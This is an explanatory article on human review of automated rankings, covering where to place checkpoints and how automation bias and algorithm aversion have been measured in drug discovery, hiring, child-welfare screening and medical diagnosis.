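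Real clerks disagree about which records match. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study of patient records in Laos, three people reviewed the same 5,740 flagged records and found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches. The final consensus was 3,191. If the consensus is right, the reviewer who found the most matches would, working alone, have added at least 218 false ones. Lam and colleagues expect such mistakes to be most common on ambiguous records, which are also the ones a pipeline is most likely to send for review.

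Strict reviewers can create a different problem by making the sample less representative. Bailey and colleagues told theirs to reject any link they weren't completely certain about, and the reviewers linked only 45% of the boys. Some of the others had died, emigrated or been missed by the census, but the linked boys still differed systematically from the full group. A researcher needs to check for this as well as for distortion from false links, which review can reduce.

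### Where to put the checkpoint

The best place for a checkpoint is before the first expensive or irreversible step, and after any automated filter that removes the same errors with little effort.

Review is worth more before an expense than after it, because a rejection saves only money the team hasn't yet spent. Suppose the $1,000 in the chemistry example consists of $600 to make a molecule and $400 to test it. The careful reviewer gains $225 per candidate by reading the list before synthesis. If the same person reviews the molecules after synthesis, a correct rejection saves only $400, while a mistaken one loses $4,600. The net result per candidate is then 0.75 × 0.5 × $400 − 0.25 × 0.1 × $4,600 − $50, a loss of $15.

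H is the main concern when a step is irreversible. A laboratory can withdraw a mistaken lead from a fingerprint search, but no one can undo an arrest. A researcher can rerun an analysis if the original files and link scores still exist, so review is more urgent before anyone publishes the result or deletes the unmerged records.

Filters should come first because a reviewer then adds value only by catching bad molecules the filter misses. Suppose a free filter rejects exactly the bad molecules that the careful reviewer would reject, and no good ones. On a list of 100, it saves $37,500, compared with the reviewer's net gain of $22,500. If the same reviewer then reads the remaining molecules, they catch no more errors but still reject a tenth of the good molecules and charge for the reading, so the checkpoint loses about $210 per candidate. The second scoring method that exposed docking artifacts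 is a filter of this kind, to the extent that it flags molecules a chemist would reject.

Bailey and colleagues found that comparing middle initials was a similarly easy way to filter census links. When both records had a middle initial and the initials differed, the link was wrong at least 87% of the time. Dropping those links from one algorithm's output cut the share of false links from 25% to 20%, while the share of boys linked fell only from 28% to 26%. Keeping only the links that two different algorithms both produced reduced the false share to 10% but missed more true matches.

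Better tuning can reduce manual review even further. In one test in *Optimizing Patient Record Linkage in a Master Patient Index Using Machine Learning*, the original settings sent 95 of the 100 true matches to a reviewer and never showed the other 5 to anyone. After tuning, the software matched 98 automatically, and a reviewer would need to read fewer than 5 pairs to find the last 2.

Within those limits, a later review can be better if the reviewer will know more by then. But the Tanzanian fieldworkers checked each link while the patient was at the clinic, before joining the records, so they could ask who else lived in the household and search again if none of the candidates fitted. A clerk reading the same records months later would have only the names, dates and villages in the file.

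## Where expert judgement improves on the ranking and where it makes it worse

The Tanzanian fieldworkers improved on the software because they could ask patients questions that the files couldn't answer. Many people expect every expert review to work this way, and their argument is simple:

1. The expert sees the machine's recommendation and can reject it.
2. The expert knows relevant things that the machine doesn't.
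3. An expert who has nothing to add can leave the recommendation alone.
4. So, apart from the cost of the expert's time, review can only improve the result.

Free information can't lower the expected result for a perfectly rational expert, who gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves. But real experts may know nothing useful that the score leaves out, or may give what they do know far too much weight. They may also fail to notice when they should leave the ranking unchanged.

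Drug discovery is a good place to test whether expert judgement improves on an automated ranking. A laboratory can make some molecules that chemists picked and others that scored well but that chemists did not pick, then count how many of each bind to the target protein.

### What chemists look for

In *Structures of the σ2 receptor enable docking for bioactive ligand discovery*, Alon, Lyu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how chemists inspect a ranked list. The team docked 490 million molecules against the σ2 receptor, a protein linked to pain and cancer, then filtered and grouped the 300,000 best-scoring molecules in the usual way. They removed any that resembled known σ2 or σ1 drugs, kept the top 5,000 groups of similar structures, and discarded strained molecules, which would need a lot of energy to bend into the shape the docking program predicted.

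Only then did the chemists look at the molecules themselves. They examined the best-scoring member of each remaining group in its predicted position, and looked for three kinds of contact with the receptor:

- a salt bridge, which is an attraction between opposite charges, with the amino acid Asp29
- a hydrogen bond with His21 or Val146
- a flat ring stacked against the ring of Tyr50 or Trp49

They also wanted variety in these contacts, so they didn't choose molecules solely by how likely they were to bind. They chose 86 molecules, and a supplier made 79 of them.

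These checks can add information because a docking score is a sum, so a molecule can get an excellent total from many small attractions while missing the most important contact. Known σ2 drugs typically carry a positive charge that pairs with Asp29, so a chemist has good reason to doubt a high-scoring molecule that lacks this contact.

Software can apply some of the same knowledge. Alon and colleagues wrote a set of rules for a "sensible" docked position. It had to include the salt bridge with Asp29 and leave no hydrogen-bond donors and fewer than three acceptors without a partner. Strain had to stay below one limit for the whole molecule and another for any single bond. The team used these rules to forecast hit rates at different scores when planning their experiment, but didn't test whether the rules could pick molecules as well as the chemists did.

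Mailhot and colleagues built one piece of expert knowledge into their software by docking only negatively charged molecules against AmpC. Once software applies a rule like this, a checkpoint is worthwhile only if the chemist notices things the rule doesn't cover.

### Chemists against the score

Some of the same researchers had already compared chemists' choices with selection by docking score, in a screen of 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a target for psychiatric drugs. From the 1,000 top-ranking groups of similar molecules, they picked 124 molecules by eye, looking for favorable and varied contacts and a lack of strain. They picked another 114 from the same ranks by score alone. A molecule counted as a hit if it displaced more than half of a known binder at 10 micromolar.

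| How the team picked them | Tested | Hits | Hits that bound below 1 micromolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 124 | 32 (26%) | 14 (11%) |
| Score alone | 114 | 26 (23%) | 7 (6%) |

The hit rates were almost the same. The team reported stronger binding among the chemists' hits, with 14 of 32 (44%) below 1 micromolar, compared with 7 of 26 (27%) of the score's hits. As shares of all the molecules tested, these are the 11% and 6% in the table. With numbers this small, the true difference between those two shares could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points in the score's favor to 12 in the chemists'.

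The chemists' picks also included a disproportionate number of the molecules that activated the receptor most strongly. However, the team has activation results for 22 of the chemists' hits and only 7 of the score's, so the chemists had about three times as many chances to find the strongest molecules. The best result also took extra work. The original sample was a mixture of forms that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, and it worked at 2.3 nanomolar. Chemists then made four of the forms separately and found that one was much stronger than the rest. It works at 180 picomolar, which makes it about 13 times stronger than the mixture.

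Before the laboratory tests, four of the researchers graded 440 docked molecules from across the range of scores. The team used the grades to predict a top hit rate of about 20%. The measured rate was about 24%, so the researchers had a good idea of how many top-ranked molecules would bind. However, they were little or no better than the score at identifying which ones.

The σ2 screen gave a much clearer result. Alon and colleagues tested 139 molecules from the three best-scoring groups, some picked by chemists and the rest by score alone. The hit rate was 67% for the chemists' picks and 33% for the others. If about half of the 139 came from each method, the true gap is probably between 18 and 50 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. To find 20 binders, a laboratory would need to make about 30 of the chemists' picks or about 60 of the others.

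Rearranging the formula for a fixed number of places gives a way to compare the two screens. With s and f again the reviewer's chances of passing a good and a bad candidate, and p and p′ the hit rates without and with review,

p′ / (1 − p′) = (s / f) × p / (1 − p).

A ratio s/f of 1 means that the reviewer does no better than picking at random, and a ratio below 1 means that review makes the list worse. If the molecules picked by score represent the pool that the chemists chose from, the σ2 chemists had a ratio of about 4, meaning they were about four times as likely to pick a given binder as a given non-binder. The D4 chemists' ratio was only about 1.2.

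Part of that difference comes from the definition of a hit. Alon and colleagues tested their molecules at 1 micromolar, a tenth of the concentration in the D4 screen, so weak binders didn't count. If only D4 molecules that bound below 1 micromolar count as good, the D4 chemists' ratio rises to about 2, which makes the two screens easier to reconcile. Inspection may do little to separate weak binders from inactive molecules but more to find strong binders. The D4 counts are too small to confirm this on their own.

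### Was it the chemists' eye?

The chemists' advantage in the σ2 screen probably came from judging how each molecule fitted the receptor. Strain can't explain it, because the team removed strained molecules from both sets. They also removed molecules similar to known drugs from both, and chose from groups of similar structures in both. In the D4 screen, avoiding strain was part of the chemists' job, but they still had little advantage in the overall hit rate.

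The σ2 chemists may also have had more scoring errors to correct. The best-scoring of the 14 score groups had a hit rate of 27%, compared with 61% for the second-best-scoring group, and the team traced much of the drop to scoring artifacts. Both figures include the chemists' picks as well as the automatic ones, so they don't measure the score's performance alone. When the team refitted the curve of hit rate against score without the chemists' picks, it peaked at 39%, compared with just over 60% for all the molecules.

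There is less evidence that the σ2 chemists found stronger binders among their hits. The journal article reports that their picks reached higher affinities, but the team measured exact affinities for 14 of the chemists' hits and only 7 of the score's hits from the top three groups. An earlier version, *Crystal structures of the σ2 receptor template large-library docking for selective chemotypes* (2021), reports that four of the chemists' picks and two of the score's bound below 5 nanomolar. If those counts refer to the same 14 and 7 molecules, the proportions are identical. Alon and colleagues wrote there that it was "less clear" whether the potencies really differed.

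In both screens, the people who picked the molecules were also study authors. They knew the docking program and its usual mistakes well, and they knew they would be comparing their picks with the program's. Wishful thinking could have little effect on the laboratory measurements, but another company's chemists might do worse with an unfamiliar program or protein. On the other hand, the hit rate may understate the value of the authors' picks, because choosing varied molecules may lower it while giving the project a better set of starting points.

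The supplier also handled the two σ2 sets differently. It delivered 93% of the chemists' picks within seven weeks, and 82% of the automatic picks within four weeks after a single attempt at each. If a molecule's difficulty to make is related to its chance of binding, this would affect the comparison, although probably not enough to explain a twofold difference. Alon and colleagues also warn that the σ2 receptor binds an unusually wide range of molecules, so laboratories shouldn't expect such high hit rates for other targets.

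Later, larger screens don't settle whether expert judgement improves on the ranking. *Virtual screening. Validated*, a blog post about the 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC screen, notes that the team chose some molecules by hand and others by score alone, unlike in the smaller screen before it. The overall hit rate rose from 11.4% to 22.4%, but the library and the selection method had both changed. Mailhot and colleagues' comparison of the 1.7-billion and 13.2-billion-molecule screens is cleaner because chemists picked both sets of 187 molecules, but that also means it can't show what the chemists contributed.

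*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports that, in smaller samples drawn from the 1,521 molecules tested against AmpC, the hit rate stabilised only once a sample contained several hundred molecules, so a fair comparison needs about that many. The D4 comparison had 238 molecules and the σ2 comparison had 139, which is enough to detect a doubling of the hit rate but not a modest improvement. Even a modest improvement could still justify a few days of a chemist's time.

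### Could another program do the chemist's job?

If the chemist's advantage comes from information that the first score misses, a second score might supply it with less effort. One did so for AmpC artifacts, but rescoring is less reliable for telling binders from inactive molecules in general. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), in *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, reanalyzed the tested molecules from ten successful screens with eight methods, ranging from simple formulas to quantum mechanics. The more sophisticated methods usually did best, but none reliably separated binders from inactive molecules in every screen. The study compared the methods only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a chemist would have done better.

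Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, measured how much different programs' mistakes overlap when predicting how a molecule sits in a protein. They compared the predictions with experimental structures of 557 molecules bound to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The errors of two neural networks, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, had a correlation of 0.72, so the two tended to go wrong on the same molecules. AlphaFold 3's errors were less correlated with the docking program's, at 0.45.

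Agreement between the two neural networks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The docking program was less accurate than either network on this task, but it is a more independent check, so Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Similarly, a chemist who was trained on the same examples as the software and looks for the same features may usually agree with it and so rarely correct it.

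### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring managers usually have information that a test lacks, because they meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied whether managers use this information well at 15 companies that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

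New employees stayed about 15% longer with the test than without it, which matters in jobs where many people leave within months and each replacement has to be trained. Hoffman, Kahn and Li then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

When managers faced similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error.

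This wasn't a randomized experiment, so managers who made many exceptions might have differed in other ways, perhaps by running less pleasant workplaces. Managers may also care about qualities other than how long someone stays, such as productivity. The study found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive, which makes that explanation less likely. But the result is an average, so some exceptions were probably good decisions, and the study doesn't show that interviews contain no useful information.

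An interview can in fact contain useful information and still make decisions worse. Suppose a test predicts how well applicants will do, with a typical error of τ. An interview gives the manager an independent estimate of how far the prediction is off, with a typical error of ν. The manager then moves the prediction by a fraction w of the amount the interview suggests. The average squared error of the final judgement is

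(1 − w)²τ² + w²ν².

The error is smallest when w = τ² / (τ² + ν²). The interview improves on the test as long as w is above zero and below twice that value. Above that, the manager would do better to skip the interview.

If the test's typical error is 5 points and the interview's is 10, the best weight for the interview is 25 / 125, or 0.2.

| Weight on the interview | Typical error of the final judgement |
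|---|---|
| 0 (test only) | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

The interview is equally informative in every row. A manager who gives it the right weight reduces the error by about a tenth, while one who trusts it completely doubles the error. The potential loss is larger than the potential gain because the interview is less accurate than the test. The argument that review can only help holds only if every expert gives the interview the right weight, as in the second row.

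### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their software went wrong. Call screeners on the county's hotline for suspected abuse or neglect decide which reports need an investigation. For each report, a program gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Some of the highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case instead.

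After the county introduced the program, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores. They could then compare how screeners responded to right and wrong scores in real cases, without planting errors.

The screeners' decisions changed after the program was introduced, so they were using it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They weren't told which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account of what had happened and the family's records, and could notice when a score didn't fit the rest of the case.

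In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the program should have calculated, and even the correct score is only a prediction. The results show that screeners resisted many of the errors caused by the fault. They don't show that the screeners' decisions were better for the children, or that screeners would notice a mistake in the program's design. A score that contradicts the records on the screen is also easier to question than one that is wrong for reasons no one can see.

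The screeners' selectivity matters a great deal. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and both kinds of error do equal harm. A reviewer who reverses ten decisions at random will correct about two errors and create about eight. To avoid making the results worse, the reviewer must be right in at least five of the ten reversals, although only a fifth of the program's decisions are wrong. So a reviewer can be much better than chance at spotting errors and still make the results worse.

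### What happens on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as those at a review checkpoint.

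The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together usually did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The second result counts against the argument that review can only help.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
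| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves and when to rely on the AI. Someone who can recognize most of the birds they are shown will often know when a label is wrong, but someone who spots fake reviews barely better than chance has little basis for overruling a program that is right 73% of the time. In the fake-review experiment, accuracy was four percentage points lower when people were involved.

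These results come from many tasks, and often from volunteers rather than professionals. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so more of today's checkpoints may resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't fully predict whether they will help. No chemist could search 490 million molecules by hand, so a chemist working alone would do far worse than a docking program. The σ2 chemists still improved the program's list because they only had to judge a few thousand molecules it had already found, and they used knowledge of the receptor that the score didn't fully capture.

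Review is therefore most likely to help when the expert has relevant information that the scorer lacks, and overrules the score only when that information is strong enough. The call screeners seem to have met both conditions. The hiring managers probably had extra information, but often overruled the score when that information was too weak to justify it. A recruiter who only rereads the résumé that the software scored may have no extra information, but could get some by phoning a former employer.

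## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of a reviewer to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. At a checkpoint, it means approving bad candidates that the reviewer had good reason to reject. The hiring managers made the opposite mistake by giving their test too little weight.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the term "automation bias" to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied how people use automated aids in aircraft cockpits. Planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews relied on guidance that was sometimes wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people who have an automated cue seem less likely to look for other information or to think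 hard about the information they have.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output, as when a chemist approves a docking artifact because the program ranked it third. An omission error is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks impossible employment dates. Good candidates that the ranking discards don't count as either, because the reviewer never sees them.

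### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Complacency is a failure to check. A reviewer who approves a list without opening any of the files is complacent, whatever they think of the software. A reviewer who reads every file closely but still gives the score too much weight shows automation bias without complacency.

Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice, or anchoring, which is the pull of the first number or answer a person encounters, whatever its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

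Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Seeing a recommendation first does not make it more likely to be right, so the extra deference has no good justification.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a machine's output too little weight. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than people overall. The same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting a wrong output and then rejecting a right one later the same day.

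### When deferring is the right decision

Suppose a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions accepts a wrong answer from a system that is right 95% of the time. Accepting it may have been a sensible decision that turned out badly, even though it looks like automation bias. If the reviewer and the system make errors independently, 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| | Reviewer would be right alone | Reviewer would be wrong alone |
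|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 |

The system and the reviewer disagree in 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of those, or 83%. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a case should therefore accept the system's answer. A reviewer who always does this accepts all 50 of the system's errors, including 40 that the reviewer would have avoided alone, but avoids 190 errors that the reviewer would have made alone. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, but the system will still be right in 150 more disagreements than the reviewer.

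Reviewers can usually also tell that some cases are clearer than others. Suppose this reviewer is right on 99% of the clear cases and 61% of the unclear ones, with 500 of each, which still averages 80%. The system is right on 95% of both. The reviewer would make 5 errors on the clear cases and the system would make 25, so the reviewer should follow their own judgement on those and defer to the system on the rest. Together they would make 30 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone and 200 for the reviewer alone.

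Whether the reviewer was biased in accepting the wrong answer depends on the evidence they had. It was automation bias if the case was clear, because the reviewer's own evidence was stronger than the system's record, but justified deference if the case was unclear. When wrongly accepting and wrongly overruling the system's answer do equal harm, a reviewer should overrule it only if they are more likely than the system to be right on that kind of case.

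The system's record also has to come from cases like the ones under review. In the earlier pool of 10,000 items, the software's list of 100 included 30 of the 50 good ones. It also correctly discarded 9,880 items, so it was right about 99.1% of the pool but only 30% of the list. A reviewer who hears "99% accurate" and approves the whole list is mistakenly applying the pool's accuracy to the list.

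Deference can make a checkpoint pointless even when it is justified. If a reviewer has no clear cases, their best policy is to accept every answer, so the organisation pays for a check with a catch rate of zero even though the reviewer isn't biased.

### Why agreement with a wrong answer is not enough

The simplest way to look for automation bias is to count how often people accept wrong outputs. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this with 59 nurses and 9 physicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the model's output for each case. The output was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases.

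The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). They made the right choice 66% of the time, although only 48% of the recommendations were right, so they were using some judgement. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

These figures don't measure how much the recommendations changed people's answers, because no one answered the cases without seeing them. A nurse who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone is still counted as accepting bad advice. If people accept 30% of a system's wrong answers but would have given the same answers 20% of the time unaided, the advice explains only 10 of those 30 percentage points.

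Figures from real practice can have the same weakness. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs. But some of the clinicians might have misread the heart trace even without the computer.

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by assigning it randomly, so that similar groups of people judge the same cases with wrong advice, right advice or none. The difference between the groups is the average effect of the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such comparisons in medicine, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians working without advice made errors in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

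The other option is to record each person's answer before and after they see the advice. This shows which answers changed and in which direction. However, people may change their answers on a second look even without advice, and committing to an answer first may make them less willing to change it.

Either design can show that wrong advice caused an error, but the person may still have been right to trust a system with a good record. Showing bias in the strict sense requires further evidence, such as that people gave the advice more weight than its accuracy justified, or that an irrelevant detail changed how readily they accepted it.

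### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, an interface showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. This category was right for all 10 mammograms in a training set, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

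| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped a lot when they were wrong, but even radiologists with nearly 11 years of experience then chose the right category less than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation in breast imaging, also found that more training protected against automation bias, although it involved only about 20 residents reading written cases.

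The 60-percentage-point gap in the table for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong AI suggestions with the help from right ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have scored 75% alone, right suggestions added about 5 points and wrong ones took away about 55.

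That difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to use such a system. In the first case, the suggestions improve these radiologists' overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 33% are wrong. In the second, the limit is about 8%. Both calculations assume that radiologists would respond to each suggestion the same way if errors became rarer.

Some of the deference was probably reasonable. The radiologists had just seen the system read ten out of ten mammograms correctly. The inexperienced group typically rated its accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. Someone who believes that should defer on any case they find unclear. The very experienced group's deference is harder to excuse, since they had much more knowledge of their own to draw on.

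The less experienced radiologists might have scored higher by deferring more, because they often disagreed with correct suggestions as well as following wrong ones. Applying the rates in the table to the 40 test mammograms gives overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%, from the least to the most experienced group. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

Omission errors have been measured more cleanly, though in a small study. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, the fall is a much better estimate of the harm from a missing prompt. The researchers deliberately included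 an unusually large number of errors, so the result doesn't estimate the effect in ordinary screening.

### Physicians with faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources as they liked. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

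Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set. Since only half the cases in the faulty set contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average difference.

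The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the result isn't just an effect of making people look at a wrong answer. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none. As with the mammograms, some of the difference may be help that the group given wrong advice missed, rather than harm from the errors. The trial also can't show whether the training was useful, because everyone had received it.

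### Recruiters' choices between equal candidates

A further difficulty in hiring experiments is that there is often no right answer to compare a decision with. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, avoided this problem by giving 528 people résumés of similar quality from candidates of different races. Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, either alone or with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favored one racial group in some conditions.

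People who worked alone, or with recommendations that favored no race, chose candidates from each group at about the same rate. When the recommendations favored one group, participants also favored it in up to 90% of cases. The résumés didn't justify this preference, so the recommendations must have caused it. In some conditions, participants favored the recommended group even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

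When two candidates are equally good, even a slight influence can settle the choice, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that people gave the AI 90% of the weight in their decisions. A biased recommendation might have much less influence if one candidate were clearly stronger. But recruiters reading the top of a ranked list often choose between similar candidates, and a small preference that always points the same way can exclude many people.

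### The effort of saying no

Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept more errors when correcting them takes more work. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform for paid tasks. Each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Four of the last seven figures were wrong.

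Half the participants could reject a figure just by marking it as incorrect. The other half also had to find and enter the right value, and they rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Since the extra work had nothing to do with whether a figure was right, this is good evidence that people's decisions were affected by something other than the information they had about each figure.

However, people who had to enter a correction were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the group that only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The people entering corrections were less willing to reject any figure, so they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Whether the requirement does harm therefore depends on which mistake matters more. If a wrong figure goes straight into a published report, accepting a few more errors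 could be much worse than rechecking a few correct figures.

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people treated the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference either. People with more negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer errors, but attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between people could explain their accuracy.

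Some participants probably accepted errors because they couldn't recognize them. Participants caught 82% of figures with a simple mistake such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rule has no evidence that the AI's figure is wrong. More skepticism would make that person reject more figures, both right and wrong, whereas learning the rule would help them tell which are wrong.

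### Pathologists before and after advice

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system that made errors of its own. Laboratories need at least 25% tumor cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

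In 67 of the 560 aided readings, an expert switched to the AI's side of the cutoff. The switch corrected an error in 29 readings and introduced an error in 38. The researchers counted those 38 as automation bias, a rate of 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found for other medical tasks.

That rate sounds low partly because the 560 readings include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and this kind of error could not occur in those cases. If, for example, there were only 112 readings in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, 38 reversals would be 34% of them. The first percentage measures how often the error occurs in the whole task, while the second measures how often an expert who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer.

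On the other hand, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. People often disagree with their own earlier estimates of tumor cells, and an expert who said 27% the first time might say 23% the second. The experiment didn't include a group that repeated the task without advice, which would have shown how often this happens.

The AI also improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the typical distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. A study that reported only the average improvement or only the reversals would have missed part of the AI's effect.

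Numerical estimates make it possible to measure how far people move toward advice, as well as whether they accept it. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and 1 means adopting it completely. In a statistical model of all the readings, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate 0.55.

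Rosbach and colleagues describe this as moderate anchoring, but the weight alone doesn't show that the experts relied on the AI too much. As with the hiring managers' interviews, the right weight depends on how accurate each source is. If the AI's typical error were half the expert's, for example, an independent AI estimate should get a weight of 0.8. A better sign of bias is that the experts still moved toward the AI's estimates when they were poor, though less than when they were good. The experts noticed some of the difference in quality, but not enough to ignore the poor estimates.

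The countdown increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in the mammography experiment.

### Experts who rely too little

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with AI support. Their average relative AI reliance was 10%, and their relative self-reliance was 86%. They seem to have relied too little on the AI, which is the opposite of automation bias.

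Researchers normally calculate these two rates from different cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. By these definitions, the dermatologists ignored about 90% of the AI's useful corrections, which is strong evidence that experts do not simply do what a machine tells them.

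The dermatologists seldom changed their minds, but this isn't evidence of good judgement. They gave up a right answer about 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer only 10% of the time when it was right, so they don't seem to have been better at recognizing good advice than bad. Dermatologists with more medical experience relied on the AI less, while those more inclined to trust technology in general relied on it more.

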